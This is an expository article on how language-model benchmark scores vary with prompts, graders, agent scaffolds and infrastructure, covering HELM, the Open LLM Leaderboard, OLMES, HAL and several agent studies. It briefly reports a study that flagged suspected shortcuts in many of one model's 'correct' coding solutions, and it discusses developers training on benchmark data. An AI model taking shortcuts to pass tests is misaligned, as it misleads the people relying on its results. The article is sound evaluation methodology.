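A shared harness also lets people check developers' published scores. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM ran 25 models through HELM on all 57 MMLU subjects, giving every model the same five examples per subject, and compared the results with the developers' own. The table shows all eight closed models (which outsiders can use only through a company's service) and five of the 17 open-weight ones.

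| Model | HELM | Developer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 73.5 | 78.5 | −5.0 |
| Claude Instant | 68.8 | 73.4 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 82.4 | 86.4 | −4.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.9 | 79.0 | −3.1 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 78.6 | 81.2 | −2.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.6 | 86.8 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 70.0 | 71.8 | −1.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73.8 | 75.2 | −1.4 |
| Mistral v0.1 (7B), open | 56.6 | 60.1 | −3.5 |
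| Llama 3 (70B), open | 79.3 | 79.5 | −0.2 |
| Mixtral (8x22B), open | 77.8 | 77.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2 (70B), open | 69.5 | 68.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma (7B), open | 66.1 | 64.3 | +1.8 |

Every closed model scored lower in HELM than its developer had reported, by 3.1 points on average. Of the open-weight models, 13 scored higher than reported, and all but Mistral 7B came within two points of the reported figure. These differences changed how some models ranked. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet both beat Mixtral 8x22B on the developers' figures but scored below it in HELM, Claude 2.1 by more than four points.

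Google's uneven comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 cannot explain the gaps in the table, though it could raise suspicion that companies inflate scores nobody can check. Google advertised 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, using a method in which the model reasons step by step, against a GPT-4 score from an ordinary five-example prompt. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. But Google had disclosed the method, and Gemini Ultra is not among the 25 models.

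Private versions may explain some of the differences between HELM's scores and the published ones. The papers on GPT-4 and PaLM 2 reported tests of internal snapshots, so HELM may have tested different versions of these two models. Stanford CRFM names no other papers that did this.

Undisclosed prompts are a weaker explanation than they seem. They make a score hard to reproduce, but most developers, including those of open-weight models, had not used a public harness. If poor documentation were the main cause, the open-weight scores should have varied more, and the closed-model scores should not all have moved in the same direction.

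How well the prompt fits the model probably matters more. HELM's prompt shows five solved questions and stops after "Answer:", which suits a model trained to continue text, but the commercial services mostly offered models tuned for conversation. Claude 2.1 has the biggest gap, and Stanford CRFM had to rewrite the prompt for it. HELM publishes all its raw prompts and the models' replies, so anyone could test this explanation by counting how many points were lost to replies in the wrong form.

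A lower score from an outside evaluator isn't necessarily more accurate. The Gemini paper reported 71.8% for Gemini 1.0 Pro. HELM's score for the model was 70.0%, while Akter and colleagues, another outside team cited by Stanford CRFM, got 65.22%. The two outside scores differ by 4.78 points, whereas HELM's and Google's differ by 1.8.

HELM's website listed two different MMLU scores for many models. The HELM Lite leaderboard used only five of the 57 subjects, including abstract algebra and US foreign policy.

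### Why identical prompts proved impossible

Stanford CRFM wanted to send every model the same text but could not. The service for Claude 2 accepted only prompts laid out as an exchange between a human and an assistant, so the team reformatted the prompt. Claude 3 accepted the standard prompt but replied in complete sentences where HELM expected a single letter, so the team added the line "Answer with only a single letter." to its prompt.

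Without the extra line, Claude 3's score would have reflected its habit of writing sentences more than its knowledge of the 57 subjects. The line was arguably help that the other models didn't get, but the same prompt gives all models the same test only if they all respond with the same kind of reply.

Evaluators must still decide how much adjustment to allow. Biderman and colleagues recommend using the same prompts unless there is a good reason not to. They also advise against optimising prompts for a particular model, and ask evaluators to disclose how much prompt engineering they did. The line for Claude 3 meets this standard because it corrects a known failure of format, gives no hint about the answers and appears in the published method. But an evaluator who spends a day on one model's prompt and ten minutes on another's can defend every change and still make an unfair comparison.

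### DROP: a fault copied from the official code

DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) is a benchmark in which a model reads a passage and then counts, sorts or calculates. Hugging Face added it to the leaderboard in late 2023 and found that most models scored under 10 out of 100, including some that did well on everything else. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* traces the low scores to two faults.

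DROP's main metric is the F1 score, which compares the words in the model's reply with those in the correct answer. If *P* is the share of the reply's words that are in the correct answer, and *R* the share of the correct answer's words that are in the reply, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

In Hugging Face's example, the correct answer was 10. The model wrote "10", left a blank line and started a new passage, imitating the few-shot examples in its prompt. Before comparing words, the software converted numbers to a standard form, so the correct answer became "10.0". But it missed numbers followed by any character other than an ordinary space, including a line break. The model's "10" was therefore not converted, did not match "10.0" and received an F1 of 0.

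Correcting the conversion would have helped only a little. Hugging Face lists seven distinct words left in the reply after clean-up, and only one would match after the correction. A correct answer would therefore still score an F1 of just 0.25 (*P* = 1/7, *R* = 1). The second fault was that the software let a model keep writing until its first full stop. Good models gave the answer and then went on to invent a question, which filled the reply with irrelevant words. The same rule cut off a decimal answer such as 12.25 at "12", and no model got any decimal answers right.

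An outside user had found the full-stop rule independently. In the thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), the user cited the leaderboard's published revision, pointed to the line of code and quoted a reply from Mistral 7B that began with the correct answer. Without the revision and a copy of the output, an outsider could have reported little more than a suspiciously low score.

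lm-evaluation-harness can save the prompt and reply for every question. Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing these records, since others can then regrade the replies without paying to run the model, even after a company has withdrawn it. Hugging Face tried this with DROP. It cut each saved reply at the first line break and recalculated the scores, which then agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks.

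Regrading could only correct the scores approximately, because it couldn't recover text the model never got to write. In about 10% of cases, the correct answer was a decimal and the reply began correctly but stopped at the decimal point. About 40% of the other replies ended in a number that the software might have cut short. Hugging Face estimated it would have to re-run over half of the examples. The last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of processor time, much of it for DROP, so the company removed the benchmark.

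EleutherAI's code had followed the official DROP code very closely. This is normally good practice, and it is the second rule in EleutherAI's order of priority, but Hugging Face concluded that the DROP evaluation itself needed a new version.

### MATH: correct answers in the wrong wrapping

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on the first leaderboard, had a similar fault. The software cut off each answer at its first colon, which penalised models that wrote long explanations and gave some models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, a score of zero. Hugging Face therefore spent a couple of weeks checking every task and its outputs by hand when it prepared the second edition in 2024.

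The check missed a larger problem. The new leaderboard included the 1,324 hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. A model had to end with the words "Final answer is", its answer and "I hope it is correct." According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), correct answers could get lost at three points:

- The software didn't find the answer if the model introduced it differently, for instance with "So it's 1/9".
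- It found the answer but could not convert it into a mathematical expression. Intervals, matrices and percentages all caused trouble.
- It converted the answer but did not recognise it as equal to the correct one. It treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, and also "k = 1" and "1".

In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the grader with its own program, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. The average model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put the answer in a typeset box that the old grader could not read. The top four models in the overall ranking kept their places, but some others rose by 200 places or more.

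Hugging Face argues that models should not lose marks for failing to follow the format in the examples, because people consulted the MATH column to find out which models were good at mathematics. Biderman and colleagues argue more generally that answer extraction favours models whose style resembles what its programmers expected, and that nobody can tell format errors from wrong answers without seeing the outputs and the extraction code.

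A shared grader's errors can still hurt some models more than others. When Hugging Face regraded DROP, it reasoned that the remaining errors gave no model an unfair advantage because they affected all of them. But on MATH, where the same faulty grader also scored every model, DeepSeek's models lost nearly two thirds of the score they should have received, while others lost little.

A shared grader also makes such faults harder to notice, because there is no second implementation to check it against. Hugging Face found the MATH problem because Qwen scored far below what its developers had reported. Developers' own figures may be promotional, but here they were the only other measurement available.

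Re-running every model after a correction is the only clean way to keep a ranking consistent, because otherwise the ranking mixes old and new scores. Hugging Face re-ran the models for MATH but decided against it for DROP. Re-running is much easier for whoever owns the computers. Even then, a research paper that copied the old MATH scores will still contain them.

### Tuning models to the test

Developers can train models to do well on a fixed public benchmark. Hugging Face found that some datasets used to train models to follow instructions included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, two of the benchmarks on the first leaderboard. A model trained on such data can score higher without getting better at the underlying skill. Harnesses can't prevent this, because developers can train on the same public questions that outsiders use to check scores.

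Hugging Face responded by replacing all the benchmarks. In June 2024, it observed that some models with high GSM8K scores got almost nothing on MATH, and that chat versions of models sometimes did considerably worse on MATH than the originals. These scores came from a grader that the company later replaced, so some of the models may have solved the problems but put their answers where the software didn't search. Otherwise, the first result looks like good evidence of tuning. For the second, Hugging Face suggested that chat training might impair mathematics by making models verbose.

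### OLMES, a standard that gives its reasons

Gu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI thought that HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard had both made the mistake of fixing a set-up without always explaining it, so model developers saw no reason to adopt it. Their written standard, OLMES, covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks and gives a reason for every set-up choice. It comes with code but can also run inside lm-evaluation-harness or HELM.

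Some of its rules cover details that other papers rarely mention. Each answer letter in the list of options has a space before it, so that most tokenisers represent the letter with the same token there as after "Answer:". Each benchmark has five hand-picked examples whose answers are spread over the letters, because a prompt in which four of the five answers are A could bias a model towards A. Prompt and answer together may not exceed 2,048 tokens for any model.

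The team ran experiments where the literature offered no clear advice. For cloze scoring, it tried four ways of handling answer length on 15 models and picked one for each benchmark. The chosen method usually scored within a point of the best one for each model. For benchmarks whose answers contain unusual phrases, the team chose a correction that subtracts the probability of each answer without the question. It avoided this correction elsewhere because of the extra computation.

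EleutherAI settles disputes in lm-evaluation-harness by looking first for agreement among trainers, which keeps its scores close to existing ones. OLMES bases these choices on evidence, even when that makes its scores differ from everyone else's. Mistral-7B scores 78.6% on ARC-Challenge under OLMES, while three earlier sources reported between 54.9% and 60.0%. Until more people adopt the standard, OLMES scores are comparable only with each other.

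Careful standards can also disagree on one model's score while agreeing closely on another's. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B scored 66.6% in Meta's own report, 66.8% under HELM and 66.6% under OLMES. Mistral 7B scored 60.1% in its developer's report, 56.6% under HELM and 64.0% under OLMES.

The 2024 standard covers only multiple-choice questions and is meant for models not yet trained to follow instructions. Gu and colleagues left written answers and step-by-step reasoning for later, so the standard is of little help in evaluating the models most people now use.

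### How much prompts matter for newer models

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, examined how four popular libraries, including lm-evaluation-harness, run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions with four options each. Each library words the prompt differently. The default temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, is 0 in lm-evaluation-harness for models accessed through a commercial service, 0.5 in two of the others and 1.0 in the fourth. One of the libraries, OpenAI's simple-evals, also varies its standing instructions by model, with a single sentence for GPT-4.1, a long text for Claude 3 Opus and nothing for reasoning models.

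Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 questions. This difference was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied by a similar amount. Developers' published scores on the benchmark also matched those from independent runs.

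The test limits how large the effect of prompts can be on this benchmark, but does not show that there is none. With 198 questions, it could easily miss a real difference of two or three points, and leading models are often no further apart than that. Epoch AI concludes that the prompt usually has a small effect when a modern reasoning model answers simple questions of this kind, but that the effect was not always small. One likely reason is that such a model writes out its reasoning first, so less depends on the single token after "Answer:". The spacing effect in Llama 3.1 8B also stopped being significant once the model reasoned before answering. Someone with two GPQA-Diamond scores four points apart should therefore repeat both runs several times before searching the prompts for a cause.

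## Choosing which scaffolds to run

Evaluators disagreed about MMLU's prompts and marking rules, but they agreed that the score should describe the model. An agent's score depends on both a model and a scaffold, so the evaluator has to decide whether it should describe the model or the whole agent. Someone choosing a model to build on wants to know which one does better with the same tools, while someone buying a finished coding assistant wants to know how much work the whole agent can do.

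These questions can have very different answers. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent fixes real problems that users reported in open-source software. The model solved 54% of the tasks in SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for this kind of work, but only 6% in a general-purpose scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1, whose tokens cost more than ten times as much, solved 54% in SWE-Agent and 42% in the general-purpose scaffold. A team that uses SWE-Agent could save money by picking o4-mini, but a team whose own scaffold resembles the general-purpose one could expect to solve far fewer tasks with o4-mini than with Opus.

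### One scaffold, the best scaffold or a grid

In a *fixed-scaffold comparison*, every model runs in one specified scaffold, with the same tools, prompts and stopping rules. Any difference in score beyond chance comes from the models or from how well each one suits the scaffold, and this design can't separate the two. Epoch AI thinks a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small one for coding, is usually enough for comparing models.

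Another option is to run each model in the best scaffold its developer offers, because a standard scaffold can greatly understate what a model can do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Yunbei Zhang, Weijie Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 72–75% in a scaffold from its developer, xAI. Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring what the strongest agents can do. Someone who wants to rule out a dangerous capability also needs the higher figure, because a malicious user would choose the stronger scaffold. But such scores don't rank the models, since one may score higher than another only because its developer's engineers wrote better retry logic.

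A *crossed comparison* runs each of several models in each of several scaffolds. The smallest version has two of each. The results of Kapoor and colleagues on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, contain this one (percentages of tasks solved):

| | SeeAct | Browser-Use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 32.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3 | 38.3 | 33.3 |
| Average | 35.3 | 35.2 | 35.2 |

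GPT-5 scores 10.3 points higher in SeeAct than in Browser-Use, and Claude scores 10.0 points lower, so the two scaffolds have nearly the same average even though the choice between them matters for each model. If model and scaffold contributed separately to the score, GPT-5 in SeeAct would score about 37.2, which is its own average plus SeeAct's tiny advantage. It scored 42.3, and the extra 5.1 points are the *model-scaffold interaction*. An evaluator who ran only SeeAct would have reported a 14-point lead for GPT-5, and one who ran only Browser-Use would have reported a 6-point lead for Claude.

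Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models do better in SeeAct. But in their table, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored higher in Browser-Use (36.3%) than in SeeAct (30.3%). Knowing who made a model is therefore not enough to choose a scaffold for it.

A crossed comparison covers only the scaffolds in the grid, and it can be expensive. One run of Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use on these 300 tasks cost $1,577. The team left out Claude Opus 4.1 because it expected to pay about $20,000.

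### How far one model's score can move

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the source of these figures, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total. They all used the same evaluation harness, and a scaffold needed only one simple function to plug into it. Before HAL, evaluators had tested four or more of the chosen models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

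On the 50 SWE-bench tasks, the team used SWE-Agent and its own general-purpose scaffold, the HAL Generalist Agent. These are some of the percentages solved:

| Model | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (low reasoning effort) | 54 | 6 | −48 |
| o3 | 46 | 0 | −46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44 | 2 | −42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 12 | −34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 26 | −24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24 | 10 | −14 |
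| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 6 | +6 |

Each task is worth two points and most of these scores come from single runs, so the differences at the bottom of the table could be partly chance. Chance can't explain a drop of 48 points, which is 24 of the 50 tasks.

The OpenAI models lost the most. In the general-purpose scaffold, o3's run cost $586 and solved nothing. This looks more like incompatibility with the scaffold than poor programming ability, much as GPT-NeoX-20B's near-chance scores came from the answer letters and not from ignorance of school science. The same scaffold can work well for o4-mini. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, o4-mini scored 58.2% in it, compared with 47.9% in Open Deep Research, a scaffold made for research.

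Kapoor and colleagues say that task-specific scaffolds consistently beat their general-purpose one. They base this on three benchmarks, including SWE-bench, where the task-specific scaffold beat the general-purpose one for 11 of 12 model settings. They left out GAIA because they had not run every combination, but the general-purpose scaffold scored higher there for six of the nine model settings they ran in both.

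Epoch AI found smaller effects on SWE-bench Verified. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points, compared with HAL's difference of 34. The score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, changed by up to 15 points. The size of a model's scaffold effect depends on the scaffolds compared and the tasks used.

A team at Shanghai AI Laboratory compared two established coding scaffolds, Mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, in *AgentCompass* (2026). On SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer software tasks, these were the averages over three runs:

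| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 78.8 | 77.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2 | 73.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.1 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 50.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.6 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.3 | 45.7 |

The top four models keep their order, and the bottom three reverse theirs. So changing the scaffold doesn't necessarily reorder the whole ranking. Two scaffolds that both work reasonably well may produce the same order for models that are far apart but different orders for the rest.

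The scores in the table are also hard to compare with developers' own figures. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 3 points below its official figure in Mini-SWE-agent and more than 4 points above it in OpenHands. GLM-5.2 beat its official score by 15 points in OpenHands. However, *AgentCompass* flagged suspected shortcuts in 39% of GLM-5.2's correct solutions on SWE-bench Pro and a related benchmark, so the higher score may overstate the model's ability to write software.

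### Solving a task and finishing the run

In *When Agents Fail*, Shao Zhang and colleagues ran a larger crossed comparison, testing four models in four general-purpose scaffolds (OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi CLI and DeepAgents) on six benchmarks, with four runs per task. One model could not process images, so they ran it on only four benchmarks. They matched the tasks, tool permissions and budgets but let each scaffold keep its own prompts and way of running the agent loop. Together with some reference systems and stress tests, these runs produced 52,168 trajectories.

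Besides task scores, they measured the *valid completion rate*, the share of runs that ended normally and left something the grader could assess. The two measures came apart most clearly for Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a benchmark of workflows that extend over several simulated days:

| Scaffold | Valid completion rate (%) | Score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100.00 | 11.96 |
| Pi CLI | 99.25 | 11.93 |
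| OpenCode | 88.00 | 70.36 |
| DeepAgents | 53.25 | 58.65 |

Checking only for crashes would not reveal any problem with Codex CLI on this model. Shao Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi stated an intention to act and then produced neither an action nor any visible text in 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs, 6.75% of the Codex CLI runs and none of the runs in other scaffolds. But the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected runs in the same scaffold, so this behavior cannot explain the 58-point difference, and the cause is still unknown.

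MiniMax M3 had the opposite problem on AgentSkillOS, a benchmark that requires agents to choose skills and deliver finished files. It scored 36.4 overall in Codex CLI. Only slightly more than a third of its runs finished validly, but those averaged about 95. The agent could do the work, and most of the points it lost came from runs that ended badly or delivered nothing usable.

Giving credit only for valid runs can change how scaffolds rank. On SWE-bench-45, a 45-task subset of SWE-bench, MiniMax M3 scored 31.1% in DeepAgents and 30.6% in Codex CLI under the benchmark's own rules. Under the stricter count, the DeepAgents score fell to 25.6% and the Codex CLI score stayed at 30.6%. The stricter score suits a buyer who needs runs to end properly, while the official score is closer to what the model can solve.

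The ranking of the models also changed with the scaffold. On SWE-bench-45, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36.1% to 30.6% in Codex CLI but lost by 32.2% to 62.8% in OpenCode. Of the four scaffolds, MiniMax scored lowest in Codex CLI on SWE-bench-45 but highest in Codex CLI on LOCA-Bench, a test of planning with long contexts. Its LOCA-Bench score was 87.0% in Codex CLI and 12.7% in Pi CLI.

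The study offers a way to choose a scaffold for an evaluator who can run only one. For each benchmark, the researchers expressed a model's score from valid runs as a percentage of its score in its best scaffold, then averaged these percentages across benchmarks. They chose a scaffold using two models and checked how well it worked for the third. This method selected OpenCode every time. OpenCode was the best choice for MiniMax and Kimi, and it came 2.7 points behind Codex CLI for Qwen3.6. The test was small, with only three models, and the order of the scaffolds below OpenCode changed when the researchers left out certain models or benchmarks.

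### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Yunbei Zhang and colleagues argue that it often does when the tasks are long and the models are similarly capable. They built three scaffolds and ran each of three models twice in every scaffold on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

The minimal scaffold added every step to the context, gave the model long tool descriptions and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved scaffold limited the context to about 32,000 tokens by summarising old steps and retrieving relevant ones. It also offered fewer tools and retried calls after temporary failures. The full scaffold added a self-check at every step, a detector for repeated actions and the ability to return to an earlier state. All runs had a limit of 50 steps.

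| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across scaffolds | 12.17 | 29.56 | 13.72 | |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, in squared percentage points. It averages 18.48 across scaffolds and 2.37 across models, which gives the ratio of 7.8.

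The study's design accounts for part of this ratio. The researchers picked three models with similar scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), which makes the denominator small, and they built scaffolds that range from almost no support to a great deal, which makes the numerator large. If they had added a fourth model that scored ten points below the average of the other three in every scaffold, the ratio would have dropped below 0.9 without any change in how scaffolds affect agents.

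Yunbei Zhang and colleagues would reply that their claim is only about comparable models, and they say explicitly that 7.8 is not a universal figure. That is fair, but it means the variance between models is small mostly because they chose comparable models. They also concede that the leaderboard they used to choose them itself depends on scaffolds.

Applying their formula to the scores of Shao Zhang and colleagues, who used existing scaffolds and a more mixed group of models, gives an idea of how much the ratio can vary. On the four benchmarks that all four models completed, the ratio is 2.8 for LOCA-Bench, 1.0 for SWE-bench-45, 0.5 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.1 for VitaBench, which tests agents on everyday services. Scaffolds affected scores on all four, but the choice of model mattered more on Terminal-Bench 2 and VitaBench.

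### Could luck explain the model differences?

Agents don't solve exactly the same tasks each time, so some of the model variance of 2.37 must come from chance. Suppose the three models were equally good in every scaffold. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of σ, then three scores that are each an average of two runs have an expected variance of

$$\frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{3}.$$

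Setting this equal to 2.37 gives σ ≈ 2.7 points. An agent's score on 100 tasks would vary this much if it had an even chance of solving 28 of them and always solved or always failed each of the other 72. So a moderate amount of luck could produce all of the reported model variance.

However, the two runs differ by only one point in six of the nine combinations and are identical in the other three. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6, which would produce a model variance of only 0.1. If these runs are typical, the models really did differ slightly.

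But such close agreement is unusual. It is what we would expect if only one or two tasks in 100 could go either way. In Shao Zhang and colleagues' study, the share of SWE-bench-45 tasks solved at least once in four attempts was 8 to 25 points higher than the average score, depending on the combination. On 100 such tasks, that implies a standard deviation of at least 1.7 points for the steadiest combination and at least 2.9 for the least steady. That study used other models in other scaffolds, so the comparison is only suggestive. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues call their pairs "final" runs and do not explain why the scores agree so closely. A few more runs would show which estimate of the noise is right.

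They also report that models swapped ranks in six of nine cases, each comparing a pair of models across a pair of scaffolds. Six is the most this design allows. With three scaffolds, any two models must finish in the same order on at least two of them, so each of the three pairs of models can produce at most two reversals. Ranking the three models at random on each scaffold would produce 4.5 reversals on average, and all six 47% of the time. The count on its own is therefore no evidence of a real interaction between model and scaffold.

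The margins are more informative. Three of the six reversals depend on half-point leads: Kimi K2.6 over GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold, and GLM-5.1 over Kimi K2.6 in the minimal one. In the first run, both pairs tied in those scaffolds, which left three reversals. Two of those three occur because GPT-5.4 leads GLM-5.1 by 2.5 and 2 points in the first two scaffolds but trails it by 2 in the third. These two reversals would be convincing if σ were 0.6 but not if it were 2.7.

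The main result about scaffolds holds at either level of noise. Noise with σ = 2.7 would contribute about 2.4 to the scaffold variance of 18.48, and every model gained between 8.5 and 13 points from the minimal to the full scaffold. For these three models, switching to a much better scaffold raised scores more than switching models did. The evidence that their ranking depends on the scaffold is weaker here than in HAL or in the study by Shao Zhang and colleagues, where some models swap ranks by much larger margins.

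### Standardise or disclose

Researchers who accept that scaffolds matter still disagree about which ones to run. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 300 tasks, all in its own scaffold. It avoided products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI because they differ in their tools and retry rules and change between releases. A product's score partly reflects its engineering, and nobody can reproduce that score once the product has been updated. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a similar problem when lm-evaluation-harness changed, but a published commit hash let them return to the old code.

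The *Claw-Eval* scaffold has no prompts, code branches or retry rules for particular models. It could still suit some models better than others, and Claude Code was one of the inspirations for its design, so Ye and colleagues checked whether it favours Claude models. One test measured how often the scaffold rejected a tool call because it didn't fit the required format. The rate was 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.3% across all 14 models. Four models from other companies had lower rates than Opus, so the format isn't fitted to Claude in particular. But both Claude models are among the six with the fewest rejections, and the other eight must have a combined rate above 3.3%. The test doesn't show how much the rejections lowered those models' scores.

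Their other argument is that models from other companies lead on some measures, including the multimodal pass rates. This is weak evidence, since a scaffold could add five points to every Claude score and another model could still lead on some measures. Running a sample of the tasks in a second scaffold would test directly whether the first one favours Claude.

Yunbei Zhang and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their scaffolds rather than have the whole field adopt one. They accept fixed-scaffold and crossed comparisons as the two valid ways of comparing models. They object to a universal standard because any scaffold contains choices that suit some models better, fixing one hides the gains from improving it, and companies compete on their scaffolds and are unlikely to agree on one. The Online Mind2Web scores support the first objection.

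Disclosure alone doesn't make two scores comparable. Suppose one company reports its model's score in Claude Code and another reports its model's score in OpenHands, both with complete documentation. The reader knows that the scaffolds differ, but not how many points the scaffold added to either score. A developer could also try ten scaffolds and document only the one with the best result. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not prevent this. Disclosure is useful mainly because it lets other people run the missing combinations of model and scaffold.

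Anyone who publishes an agent score should therefore disclose the scaffold. Anyone who claims that one model is better than another should also run both in at least one common scaffold, and preferably in two with different designs. If a model leads in only one of the two, its lead may be specific to that pairing of model and scaffold, so the evaluator has learned little about the model itself. Running these comparisons on coding tasks need not be expensive. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues report about $216 in model costs for all nine combinations they tested.

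### When adapting a scaffold is fair

HELM added a line to Claude 3's prompt asking for a single letter, which let its software read answers the model could already give. Scaffolds sometimes need similar repairs. If a scaffold expects commands in one format and a model writes them in another, the agent fails regardless of its ability at the task. An evaluator can detect this mismatch by counting rejected calls and reading some trajectories.

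Kapoor and colleagues found a contradiction worth fixing between the instructions in AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, and those in the scaffold. The benchmark told agents to return an empty answer if they could not find the information, while the scaffold told them to return an answer and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some models wrote a paragraph explaining why they were abstaining, which the grader treated as a wrong answer. Removing the contradiction would help the models that had followed the scaffold's instruction, without helping any model find the information.

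With agents, it is often harder to separate a repair from help with the task. HELM's extra line gave Claude no information about US foreign policy, but most changes to a scaffold affect how the agent works. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues' three scaffolds contain both kinds of change. From the trajectories, they concluded that the improved scaffold gained partly from stricter formatting and clearer error messages, which reduced malformed output. It also gained from retrieving earlier steps, which kept the model from losing track of what it had found. The full scaffold also caught incomplete fixes before the agent submitted them.

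An evaluator could defend giving one model a more tolerant parser if the stricter parser already accepted the other models' commands. Giving only one model the self-check would be unfair, because noticing that a fix is incomplete is part of the skill under test. An evaluator who includes the check should give it to every model.

An evaluator who adjusts the scaffold, runs the benchmark and keeps whatever raises the score is tuning to the test, even if each adjustment looks like a harmless repair. Epoch AI gives this as a reason not to customise the scaffold for each model. The evaluator can reduce the risk by making all changes on separate practice tasks, spending similar effort on every model and freezing the scaffolds before the scored run. Publishing the scores from before and after the changes shows readers how much difference they made.

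These precautions matter more now that software can improve scaffolds automatically. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues cite a method called AHE that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% by revising the scaffold. People who use the revised scaffold on similar work benefit from such a gain. But the more the method fitted the scaffold to the tasks used for the final score, the less the gain is likely to extend to new tasks.

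In the worst case, the scaffold includes tasks from the test. Kapoor and colleagues evaluated several models on TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, using a scaffold from its official code repository. After spending about $1,000, they discovered that the worked examples in the scaffold's prompt were test tasks, so they discarded the results. The problem had not been apparent from the scores, and they found it by having a language model search the logs for suspicious behaviour.

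## Matching the environment, the budget and access to the model

Two evaluators can run the same model in the same scaffold and still get different scores because their computers differ. This barely matters on MMLU, where the model picks a letter and a different graphics processor changes that letter only when two options are nearly tied. But an agent does its task by installing programs, compiling code and running tests on the computer, and each of these steps can fail for lack of memory or time.

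The amount of memory available to an agent can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a February 2026 post about an experiment that measured the size of such effects, gives the example of bn-fit-modify, a Terminal-Bench task about fitting a statistical model. Some models start by installing a standard set of Python data-science packages. This works on a computer with plenty of memory, but on a smaller one the installation uses up the memory and the run ends before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and never reach the limit.

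### How a memory peak ends a run

Anthropic ran the experiment because its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was how its cluster enforced the recommended memory for each task. Software that runs containers has one setting for the memory it reserves for a container and another for the hard limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic's cluster used the recommended figure for both. Suppose that figure is 4 GB, and an agent normally needs 3 GB but briefly needs 4.2 GB while compiling a file. The software kills the container, even if the machine has memory to spare. The official leaderboard used a hosting service that tolerated short peaks.

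Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold on the same tasks under six resource settings. The strictest setting (1x) used the recommended amounts as both reservation and limit, and the most generous had no limit.

- From 1x to 3x the recommended amounts, the share of runs lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The success rate rose by just under 2 points at most, which was within the noise (p = 0.40).
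- From 3x to no limit, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, to 0.5%, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points.

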